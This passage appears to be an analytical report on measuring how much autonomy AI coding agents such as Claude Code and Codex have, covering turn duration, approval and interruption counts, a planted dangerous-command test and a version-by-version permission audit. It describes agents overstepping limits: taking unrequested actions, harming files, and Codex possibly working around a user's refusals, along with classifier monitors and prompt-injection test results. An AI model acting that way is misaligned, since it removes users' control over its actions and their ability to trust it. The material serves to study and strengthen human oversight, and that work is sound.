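It also found that 83% of turns beyond the 99.9th percentile had low supervision, meaning the person was active for at most 30% of the time, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th. The comparison overstates the difference in behaviour, because two minutes spent on a prompt is two thirds of a three-minute stretch but only 2% of a 94-minute one.

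Unlike Anthropic, Jellyfish saw duration jump with a new model. The 99.9th percentile duration for Claude Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90 by late April, within the 70 to 100 minutes Jellyfish had recorded for Opus 4.6. Early adopters are probably among the most ambitious users, which would explain why the spike faded as others switched. A reviewer who checked duration only in the first days after release would have overestimated the lasting change.

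### What distorts duration

Duration can change for many reasons besides a change in autonomy:

- A faster model shortens turns. Anthropic offers a mode for Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as fast, so a ten-minute turn spent entirely on generating text would take four minutes.
- Subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts, can work on parts of a task at the same time and shorten the turn. Baumann and colleagues found at least one in 48% of Claude Code sessions.
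- Parallel runs increase the amount of unattended work without lengthening any single turn.
- New users can pull the tail down. If newcomers account for half of all turns but none of the long ones, the overall 99.9th percentile falls to the established users' 99.8th. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, which is one of Anthropic's explanations for the decline. The other is that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.
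- Waiting lengthens turns if the clock includes it. In one of the five research runs described earlier, usage limits added 6.3 hours of waiting.
- Instructions about time change how long an agent works. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, added one instruction to each task requesting a duration, from about a minute to several days. Astra, an OpenAI model, kept to the requested time, but Anthropic's Fable did not. A release that follows such instructions better could have longer turns even if users asked for the same things as before.

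Run-time measures limited to interactive sessions also miss the runs with the least human involvement. The Codex run times exclude batch scripts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) also covers only interactive use, though the company says other use makes up a substantial share of activity. If customers move their longest jobs from interactive sessions to a nightly schedule, the longest measured runs will get shorter while autonomy rises. Scheduled runs may also be short even when they are highly autonomous. In the February study's API sample, automated checks of system health averaged 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy, one of the highest scores, but such a check may take only seconds.

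### When the model becomes twice as fast

An invented example shows how to separate speed from autonomy. A programmer gives an agent 12 tasks a day, one at a time, and lets it work without approvals. Each task takes 40 actions, such as reading a file or running a test, and each action takes 30 seconds. The next release cuts the time per action to 15 seconds. The table shows three ways the programmer might respond.

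| | Turns per day | Actions per turn | Minutes per turn | Agent-hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| New model, same habits | 12 | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| New model, three agents at once | 36 | 40 | 10 | 6 |
| New model, tasks twice as large | 12 | 80 | 20 | 4 |

If an agent works twice as fast and people use it the same way, turn duration halves even though the agent does as much without a person as before. Actions per turn stay at 40, which shows that the fall in duration comes from speed. Agent-hours, the running time of all agents added together, can't show this because they halve too.

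If the programmer runs three agents at once, actions per turn also stay at 40, but agent-hours rise from four to six. If the programmer uses one agent but gives it tasks twice as large, duration and agent-hours both return to their old values. Only actions per turn rise, because the agent now does twice as much between instructions. A company therefore needs both companion measures and should record model speed with them.

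Data on actions per turn are already available for real products. Anthropic found that each prompt in interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes to over 100. *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of 4,265 Claude and Codex sessions, found a similar average of 10.8 tool calls per request. The number of actions also varies with who makes the decisions. Claude took about 16 actions per turn when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions.

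The average number of actions per prompt also depends on the mix of users, because sessions with novices averaged about five and those with experts about 12. If experts' share of sessions rose from 20% to 40% and novices made up the rest, the average would rise from 6.4 to 7.8 without anyone changing their habits. Actions also vary in size, since one command can run a script that edits a hundred files. If a new release led the agent to write such scripts, the count would fall even though the agent did the same work.

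Agent-hours relate more directly to oversight because one person's attention is limited. If an OpenAI employee with 71 agent-hours in a day spent an eight-hour working day only watching agents, one at a time, they could give an average of less than seven minutes of attention to each agent-hour.

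## Counting human approvals, interruptions and questions

Agent-hours set an upper limit on the attention a person can give each agent, but the person may give far less. Product logs can help show how much they give, because they record when the agent asks permission, when the user answers or interrupts, and when the agent stops to ask a question. These events are easy to count, but it is harder to tell whether a change in a count comes from how people supervise or from the product's design.

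### Four counts

| Count | How to calculate it | What can change it while supervision stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts per session | Times the agent paused to ask permission for an action, divided by sessions | A sandbox lets routine commands run without a prompt |
| Share approved | Prompts the user allowed, divided by prompts the user answered | The product stops asking about harmless commands, so more of the remaining prompts are doubtful |
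| Interruptions per turn | Turns the user stopped before the agent had finished, divided by all turns | Longer turns give the user more chances to step in |
| Questions per turn | Turns the agent ended by asking the user something, divided by all turns | Users write clearer requests |

Product teams can quickly change how many approval prompts users see. According to the survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Code showed 84% fewer prompts when commands could run freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area where they can't affect the rest of the computer.

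*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger drop at OpenAI. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have stopped the agent until the user answered. Under Auto-review, a second agent judged those requests and rejected seven. Codex then found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three. Prompts fell from 7.2 per 100 actions to 0.03, a drop that did not depend on how attentive the users were.

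Interruptions are a small part of how users correct agents. In the public sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they pushed back in their next message by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Most correction therefore came after the agent had stopped working and its actions had taken effect. A language model assigned the pushback labels, after the researchers tested it against experts' labels.

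### Approvals and interruptions at Anthropic

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

These curves compare users with different levels of experience, so a product's average can rise just because its mix of users changes. Suppose experienced users fully auto-approve 40% of their sessions and newcomers 20%. If experienced users account for 30% of all sessions, full auto-approval covers 26% of sessions. If sign-ups slow and experienced users' share rises to 60%, full auto-approval covers 32%.

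Part of the rise may also come from differences between the users who reach high session counts and those who don't. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start. Following the same accounts over time would show how much their habits changed.

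Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. This fall is compatible with the rise in interruptions because the two counts seem to measure different things. If people interrupt 9% of turns, a session would need about 37 turns to contain 3.3 interruptions, and a typical Claude Code session has about four turns. Anthropic's staff may work in longer sessions, but "interventions" probably includes other human input.

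Anthropic compared tasks instead of users on its public API. Humans were involved in some form in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this is because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

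Anthropic calls its figures for human involvement, 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, upper bounds, but the true gap could be larger or smaller than 20 points. Claude could count a human as involved when, for example, an agent was only moderating a user's message. If such jobs are mostly simple, the error inflates the 87% more than the 67%, and the true gap is smaller. The company should also publish involvement by complexity in each period, because if a tenth of all calls moved from the simplest tasks to complex ones, overall involvement would fall by two points even if people supervised each kind of task as before.

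### Questions the agent asks

Agents can also involve people by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster than users' interruptions as tasks became more complex. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous and interprets these stops as Claude limiting its own autonomy. It cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

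A change in the number of questions means little without the reasons. Claude sorted 500,000 completed turns by why it had stopped, and the most common reasons were:

- to offer a choice between approaches (35%)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- to request missing credentials or access (12%)
- to get approval before acting (11%)

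An agent that lacks a password can't continue without it, so requests for credentials don't show how independently it would otherwise act. But when an agent offers a choice between approaches, it hands a decision to the user. If a new model began to make those choices itself, about a third of the agent's stops could disappear. Autonomy would rise without any change to the permission settings, and approval counts would not show it.

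Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification, although about 69% of their data came from Claude Code. Their finding may differ from Anthropic's because of definitions, since Anthropic's list includes stops that aren't requests for clarification in the ordinary sense. Baumann and colleagues also studied a different group of developers, early adopters who had chosen to publish their logs. Each series can show a trend in its own population, but their levels are hard to compare.

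Questions can also replace approval prompts. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier, rather than the user, checks actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), when the classifier blocks something, Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user for approval. A company that counted only prompts would miss these questions.

### Monitoring or fading attention

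Anthropic interprets the February results as showing that users supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong, and the rise in interruptions suggests that they are actively monitoring it. On this view, effective oversight means being in a position to intervene and doesn't require approving every action.

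The alternative is that people's attention fades as they get used to the tool. The rise in interruptions is only weak evidence against this, because interruptions can also rise when people supervise less. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing a permission prompt. At the overall refusal rate for Claude Code in August 2026, 3% of prompts, a user who sees four prompts per turn would refuse at least one in about 11% of turns. Switching to full auto-approval would remove those refusals, and a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would replace only about a third of them.

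Longer turns could also produce the rise. If users were equally likely to interrupt at each action, turns with 1.8 times as many actions would raise the rate from 5% to 9%. In Anthropic's June data, prompts from experts set off more than twice as many actions as prompts from novices, although expertise here means expertise at the task, not experience with Claude Code. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving actions.

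Only some interruptions involve catching mistakes. In 32% of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 14%, users had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If these shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt to add context or correct Claude in only about 3% of turns.

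Interruption counts also leave out every mistake that nobody noticed. An attentive user with a reliable agent and an inattentive user with an unreliable one may interrupt equally often. Code acceptance has the same problem. Baumann and colleagues found that 65.0% of agent-written code survived into users' commits when the agent wrote nearly everything, compared with 55.9% when people and agents wrote the code together. They note that the difference could come from better-targeted output or from less scrutiny. Researchers can't tell which without knowing how many problems there were to catch.

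### Why approvals do not measure review

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. It uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and concluded that many users were approving prompts reflexively.

The approval rate alone can't show whether users read the prompts they approve. If one prompt in a thousand is for a dangerous action, a user who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9%, compared with 100% for a user who approves without reading. Ordinary refusals, such as declining a command because it's slow, would easily hide a difference that small.

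The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous. Refusals fell by more than half, which would fit declining scrutiny. But Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on 24 March, between the two figures (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). People who switched to it stopped answering most prompts, so the later figure may describe a different group.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. Plans are easier to read, and people care more about them. Anthropic's June study found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. However, rejecting a plan is often an ordinary request for changes, so the gap in rejection rates doesn't measure how much better people are at spotting danger in plans.

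Many prompts would be hard to judge even with full attention. Most approval prompts in commercial products consist of a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper analyses 290 reports of agents harming files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. Of those, 80 involved an auto-approved action and 31 an uninformative prompt, with some involving both. The reports show how approval fails, but they can't be used to calculate how often it fails per prompt.

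*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an approval prompt sometimes can't contain the information a user needs to judge an action. Uploading a file, for instance, may be harmless or serious depending on what the agent copied into it ten steps earlier. The paper also cites older research in which few phone users paid attention to permission screens when installing apps, and people accepted consent dialogs that resembled familiar boilerplate.

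The share of prompts approved also leaves out everything the product no longer asks about. When a user clicks "don't ask again", the log records one approval and no later prompts of that kind. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules allowed any command that runs Python, which amounts to allowing almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of staff allowed every command beginning with the word "python".

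### The planted dangerous command

A more direct way to measure review is to show people a prompt that they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who worked in a test environment rather than in their own code. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

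Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused a command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, and its rate stayed flat regardless of session length. In 800 cases it blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six it allowed a command that the tester had refused.

Anthropic commissioned the experiment, sells the product being tested, and published the result to justify making auto mode the default. The programmer Willison (2026) agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking people to click OK every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour, but wanted more independent confirmation of the security claims in Anthropic's announcement.

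The setting could have lowered the catch rate. The testers had no files or customers of their own at risk, so they had less reason to read carefully than a developer working on a live system. But knowing they were being evaluated would have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and people would probably catch fewer subtle ones. The sample is large enough that chance accounts for only about two percentage points either way on the 13.6%, so these differences in setting are the main uncertainty.

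The fall from 17% to 5% is the most useful result for detecting drift because it links attention to the number of prompts already seen. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position of the planted prompt at random. If testers who clicked quickly were also more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the fall would come from a change in which testers remained. A repeat of the experiment should assign the position at random.

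Other evidence suggests that approval often fails to stop unwanted actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of work, during which it attempted actions beyond what they had asked for. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), participants explicitly approved most of these actions.

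Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade each one for harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and tasks, so the difference may not come from the mode. Still, manual approval evidently didn't prevent all serious harm.

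### What practitioners report about their attention

In a study published in October 2026, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers: 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring".

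People probably overstate how carefully they review permission requests. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only about 48% said they read requests carefully. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions. By comparison, only 17% of Anthropic's testers caught a dangerous command, even early in a session. The two groups and settings differ, but the gap is a reason not to use surveys as the main indicator of review.

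The survey partly supports both readings of the interruption data. About 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the result afterward. But 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Respondents watched more closely when the work was important or risky, and some interviewees reviewed less under deadline pressure. A product's average interruption rate therefore combines tasks that users supervise closely with tasks they barely supervise.

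Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue or time pressure. When a product learns from past approvals which actions to allow, tired users who approve everything can cause the next release to stop asking. Autonomy then rises even though neither the users nor the company chose the increase.

Refusal counts can be misleading too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging, after which Codex stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its alternative approach respected the boundary. The log of that session would show a few refusals followed by a drop in prompts, whether Codex had complied with the refusals or found a way around them.

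### Counts to report together

A company should report the following counts for each release:

- **The route by which actions ran.** This is the share of actions that a person approved individually, that ran under a standing rule or inside a sandbox, that an automated check allowed, and that ran with no check at all. Keeping automated checks separate leaves open whether they should count as confirmation.
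- **Approval prompts per session and per 100 actions.** The second figure stays comparable when sessions get longer.
- **The share refused, separately for commands, file changes and plans.** A combined rate would rise if the product simply presented more plans.
- **Interruptions per turn and per 100 actions, with the reasons.** Corrections in the user's next message belong beside them, since they are far more common.
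- **Questions per turn, with the reasons.** Requests for credentials should be separate from choices that the agent hands to the user.
- **The share of planted dangerous prompts that people refuse.** The company should run this test with recruited testers, randomise the position of the prompt and keep the set of commands comparable between releases.

Each count except the last needs a breakdown by permission mode and, to expose composition effects, by how long people have used the product.

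The planted-prompt test is the most expensive item, but the others are hard to interpret without it. Suppose approval prompts per 100 actions fall by half after a release while interruptions and refusals stay flat. If testers refuse dangerous prompts as often as before, the product may simply be showing fewer unnecessary prompts. If they refuse half as many, the remaining approvals provide less protection than in the previous release. Because testers have little at stake, the change in their refusal rate between releases is more informative than the rate itself. The test also covers only people who still see prompts. For sessions on full auto-approval, the company would need to have an agent make a visible mistake partway through a task and measure how many testers stop it before it finishes.

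## Auditing default permissions from one version to the next

How many approval prompts people see depends mostly on the product's default permissions. An auditor can check these directly by installing each version, having the agent attempt the same actions, and recording which ones need a person's approval. The results show what the product permits by default, but not how people use it, so they can't replace the counts from logs.

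### The audit in six steps

1. List the product's surfaces, meaning the different ways of running it. Claude Code runs in a terminal, in code editors, in a desktop app, in the cloud and from scripts with nobody present, and each can have its own default.
2. Make a clean install of the version on a disposable virtual machine with a new account. Old settings can carry over unexpectedly. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a fix for a fault in Visual Studio Code that could start a new session in an earlier permission mode after the user had picked a new one in another tab.
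3. Have the agent attempt a fixed list of about twenty actions.
4. Record whether each action ran with no check, ran after an automated check, made the agent ask a person, or was blocked.
5. Calculate the breadth score, which is the share of attempted actions that ran without a person. It includes actions that ran after an automated check.
6. Repeat the audit for the next version and compare the results action by action.

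A list of twenty might look like this:

- Read: a project file, and a file elsewhere on the computer.
- Edit: a project file, a file that runs when the computer starts a shell, and the agent's own settings.
- Delete: a file the agent made, an older project file, all changes not yet saved in the version history, and the home directory.
- Install: a package the project already lists, a new package, and a script downloaded from the web.
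- Fetch: a public web page, and data from a service that needs a saved password.
- Push, which means uploading code to a shared repository: to a side branch, to the main branch, and as a force push that overwrites the existing history.
- Send: a comment on another team's project, and a file containing a dummy password to an outside site.
- Pay: an order in a dummy shop.

The numbers in this table are invented.

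| Outcome | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran with no check | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Ran after an automated check | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Asked a person | 17 | 14 | 1 |
| Blocked | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Breadth score | 15% | 25% | 65% |

Between versions B and C, the breadth score rises by 40 points, but the number of actions a person decides falls from 14 to one. Five of the 13 actions that a person no longer decides are now blocked automatically, a change the score doesn't count. The auditor should therefore publish all four rows.

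The score also gives every action the same weight. If a new version let the agent place orders but began to ask before it edited a startup file, the score would stay the same, so the comparison has to go action by action.

### Test conditions that change the result

In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier that reviews actions considers what the user asked for, so the wording of a request can affect what it allows. According to Anthropic's documentation, telling Claude "you can force-push" doesn't lift a block, but also naming the branch can. An auditor who dictates the exact command may therefore see an action run that the classifier would have blocked if the agent had chosen it on its own.

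Each action needs two tests, one in which the auditor tells the agent to take the action and one in which the auditor assigns a task where the action is a tempting shortcut. To test a force push the second way, the auditor could ask the agent to upload work to a branch whose history conflicts with that work. If the agent never attempts the action, the auditor should record that separately and leave it out of the score, because it reflects the model's behavior rather than the permissions.

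Each test also needs a new session, because Claude Code goes back to prompting the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. An auditor who tried four forbidden actions in a row would record the fourth as "asked". Each test should also run several times, because a model may judge the same command differently from one run to the next.

The auditor should also leave some prompts unanswered to see what happens without a person's response. In auto mode, if Claude tries to delete the home directory, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, Claude Code denies the command and Claude continues with the rest of the task. But until version 2.1.200, dialogs in which Claude asked the user a question continued by default without an answer, according to a copy of the release notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*. An auditor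 who always answered promptly would have wrongly recorded that Claude needed a person's answer to continue.

### How Claude Code moved to auto mode

Before March 2026, Claude Code asked for approval of every file write and shell command by default, a setting Anthropic called "purposefully conservative". The dates below come from Anthropic's announcements, weekly release summaries and *Changelog* (2026).

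| Date in 2026 | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | 2.1.83 | Auto mode opens as a research preview on the Team plan |
| 16 April | 2.1.111 | Subscribers on the Max plan can use it with the model Opus 4.7 |
| 18–22 May | 2.1.143 to 2.1.149 | It reaches the Pro plan |
| 1–5 June | 2.1.158 | Customers of three cloud services can opt in |
| 10 July | 2.1.207 | It becomes generally available |
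| 14 August | 2.1.228 or later | New sessions on Pro, Max and Team start in auto mode |
| 25–28 September | 2.1.283 or later | Terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan and provider |
| 22 October | | Anthropic announces that auto mode will be the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team from the following week |

Auto mode went from preview to default in 143 days. Because it was optional until the last day, a breadth score for default sessions would have barely changed before then, even as Anthropic removed the obstacles to auto mode one by one.

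Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reports that Team users needed an administrator's approval to use auto mode at launch. They also had to start the program with a special flag, which the April release dropped. An older copy of the documentation, Arantic's *Auto mode*, describes an opt-in prompt the first time a user switched to the mode. Users now switch with a key combination and no confirmation. On the cloud services, version 2.1.207 removed the opt-in requirement after about five weeks, according to Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026).

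An audit should therefore also record how many steps separate a new user from the least supervised setting, and who has to take them. Such an audit of Claude Code would have shown that number falling several times before August.

The change of default affected some actions much more than others. Anthropic's documentation is detailed enough to predict the outcome for ten of the twenty actions when the user hasn't specifically asked for them. A real audit would have to test these predictions.

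| Action | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | Runs | Runs |
| Edit a project file | Asks | Runs |
| Install a package the project lists | Asks | Runs after check |
| Request a public web page | Asks | Runs after check |
| Push to the main branch | Asks | Runs after check |
| Force push | Asks | Blocked |
| Discard unsaved changes | Asks | Blocked |
| Download and run a script | Asks | Blocked |
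| Send a password to an outside site | Asks | Blocked |
| Delete the home directory | Asks | Asks, then blocks after two minutes |

On these ten actions, the breadth score rises from 10% to 50%. Auto mode is also stricter about four of them, which a user on manual approval could allow with one click. Since users approved 97% of prompts, many of the actions marked "asks" in the middle column would in practice have run. The audit measures what the product requires of people, so it overstates how much protection the older default gave.

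Besides changing how approvals work, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's request relies on them. Changing the default could therefore have reduced the number of questions per turn as well as the number of approval prompts, even with the same model.

### Exceptions, and offers to switch

Auto mode is the default only for certain sessions. According to Anthropic, sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and for models that auto mode doesn't support, such as Opus 4.5. Administrators can turn auto mode off for everyone, and a default that a user has already chosen stays in place. On Windows without a Linux layer, the auto mode default required version 2.1.233, five version numbers later than on other systems.

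On 29 September, Anthropic changed the default permission mode from Manual to auto for scripted runs on third-party cloud providers and those with telemetry turned off (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2.1.302 returned them to Manual, where Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the developer has set up another way to approve it. An audit of only the terminal would have missed both changes, which affected runs that nobody watches.

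Users who keep manual approval still get invitations to leave it:

- Claude Code asks people who had set another default, once, whether they want to change it to auto mode. In its August release summary, Anthropic (2026) said the old setting would stay unless they accepted. In late September it extended the offer to users on outside cloud providers.
- Since version 2.1.247, the permission prompt for a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode".
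- When Claude presents a plan, one way to approve it is "Yes, and use auto mode".
- Since 23 September, a usage report has included an estimate of how many recent prompts auto mode could have handled.

All of these offers lead toward auto mode. The option inside the permission prompt deserves the most attention, because a user may see it many times a day, often when tired of prompts. An audit should record each offer, its wording and how often it appears. The share of sessions in auto mode can rise between two versions with identical defaults, and this record could help explain why.

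### Defaults in Codex, Copilot and Cline

OpenAI's Codex handles permissions differently, with one setting for its sandbox and another for its approval policy, according to Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026), a post on a small engineering blog. As of March 2026, Codex worked by default inside the sandbox with limited network access and asked for approval before exceeding those limits. Auto-review, described earlier, hands those requests to a second agent. Codex also has a mode called Full Access.

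The June 2026 release notes for Visual Studio Code don't make clear which of GitHub Copilot's three permission levels a new chat starts in, so an auditor would have to open a chat to check. Cline, another coding agent, has a more granular system that lets users choose which categories of action to approve automatically, according to Flowhat.

The names of these products' modes are a poor basis for ranking them because they don't mean the same thing in each product. In Codex, an action can run without a prompt because the sandbox confines it. In Claude Code's auto mode, an edit to a project file runs without review, while a package installation runs after a review. Running the same twenty actions in each product, and in others such as Cursor or Google's coding agent, gives a fairer comparison.

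Products with equal breadth scores could still differ in risk. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each, in which the agent reads text designed to make it act against the user. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded under Auto-review and 19.03% under Full Access. Claude models with permission checks bypassed had an average rate of 0.09%, lower than the OpenAI model's rate with its reviewer switched on.

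The model mattered more than the permission mode in this test. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, made the comparison and notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. The testers had also optimised the attacks against an earlier Claude model, and Anthropic may have trained its newer models to resist them. Still, the result shows why a breadth score can be useful for tracking one product over time but poor for ranking different products by safety.

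### Settings that change without a new version

Many products fetch feature flags, settings that the company controls from its servers, so a version number doesn't reliably indicate how a product behaves. Claude Code 2.1.228 is the earliest version that can start in auto mode by default. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.228~v2.1.229 Major Updates* (2026) appeared on 13 August, the day before the default changed to auto mode. The same copy of the program may therefore have started sessions in Manual on 13 August and in auto mode a day later.

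Anthropic can also turn auto mode off from the server, and new sessions then start in Manual. It has moved the checking of actions to the server in stages, reaching personal and Team plans in version 2.1.271 and Enterprise customers in 2.1.278. From 23 September, server-side checks also covered read-only and sandboxed shell commands, so two users with the same version could have had different actions reviewed.

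An old version installed today may follow today's feature flags, so testing it now can't reliably show how it behaved when it was new. The auditor has to test each version at release and keep the recordings.

Testing with and without flags helps separate the two sources of change. On 6 November, Anthropic added a setting that stops Claude Code from fetching flags, so every flag takes its built-in value. If an action runs without asking when flags are on but asks for permission when they are off, the company can probably change that behaviour remotely. The comparison isn't perfect, because the same release made auto mode ask about or deny some actions when flags are off and the server can't check them.

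Each additional plan or platform adds to the number of tests. Claude Code has six kinds of account (Pro, Max, Ultra, Team, Enterprise and API) and is available through at least three outside cloud services. With five surfaces and two groups of operating systems, that makes up to 90 combinations, and running twenty actions in each would take up to 1,800 tests. It would be faster to check the starting mode in every combination, which takes a minute each, and run the full list once for each mode. A few spot checks would then show whether a mode behaves the same on different surfaces.

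### Documentation and mode names

Documentation describes the current version, and companies edit it without showing the old text. The title of Anthropic's August announcement now includes the Ultra plan, but the text still gives 14 August as the date for Pro, Max and Team only. It also still describes auto mode as optional for Enterprise customers, so someone who read only the announcement would miss that the default changed in September for terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions.

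Official sources can also differ on timing. The changelog lists the September extension in two entries, one on 25 September for outside cloud providers and sessions with telemetry off, and one on 28 September for every plan and provider. The documentation lists the whole change under version 2.1.283. An auditor who needs the exact version should test the releases before and after the reported change and save a dated copy of the documentation with each one.

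Mode names can be misleading. Claude Code's manual approval mode was originally called "default". Version 2.1.200 renamed it Manual in the menus, but settings files still store it as `default`. Since August, most new sessions on personal plans have started in a different mode. An analyst who assumed that users had changed nothing in sessions logged as `default` would therefore be wrong about most of them.

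A mode can also keep its name while its scope changes. In early June, Anthropic made the mode that accepts file edits automatically ask before writing files that can run code, such as shell startup files (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Code 2.1.183 made auto mode block several commands that destroy uncommitted work unless the user had asked for that (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.183*). Both changes reduced autonomy. A new name alone doesn't mean new behaviour. In December, Visual Studio Code's "Edit automatically" became "Accept edits" to match the name used elsewhere.

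The quality of the automated check can change too. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the classifier with synthetic examples, then strengthened it. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the stronger version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Those few actions went from "blocked" to "ran after check". Twenty actions are too few to detect such small shifts, so the auditor should also note which model does the checking.

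### Limits outside the mode menu

Some changes to autonomy don't involve permission modes. In the first week of August, Anthropic removed a limit of 200 subagents per session. On 9 November, it raised from 10 to 20 the number of messages a desktop app session can send to the user's other sessions before it has to wait for the user to type. Neither change would affect a breadth score based on single actions, so the audit should include a short list of numerical limits, such as how many helpers an agent can start and how long a background command can run.

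Default limits can change within days. On 29 September, Anthropic gave background commands a time limit of 30 minutes by default and two hours at most. Three days later, it narrowed the limit to unattended sessions, such as scripted and cloud runs. A quarterly audit would probably have found only the later rule.

New features can also open routes around existing permission prompts. In October, Claude Code gained mods, which are plugins that can change the program's deeper behaviour. According to Anthropic, a mod's own use of tools hasn't triggered a permission prompt since 9 November, even where a user's rule requires one. Rules that forbid an action still apply. In auto mode, mods that Claude writes also turn on without a prompt. An action list from August contains no mods, so the auditor should review the list at each release, add new routes to the same actions, and rerun the additions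 on the previous version where possible. Without the rerun, the score may rise only because the list has changed.

### Why to record the sandbox separately

A permission prompt lets the user decide whether an action starts, and a sandbox limits what the action can reach once it runs. Either can change without the other. Suppose version A of a product asks before running each command but has no sandbox, while version B never asks but confines commands to the project folder and blocks network access. The breadth score rises sharply from A to B, yet a harmful command can do less damage in B than one that a tired user approves in A. If version C then removes the sandbox, the breadth score stays the same while the possible damage grows.

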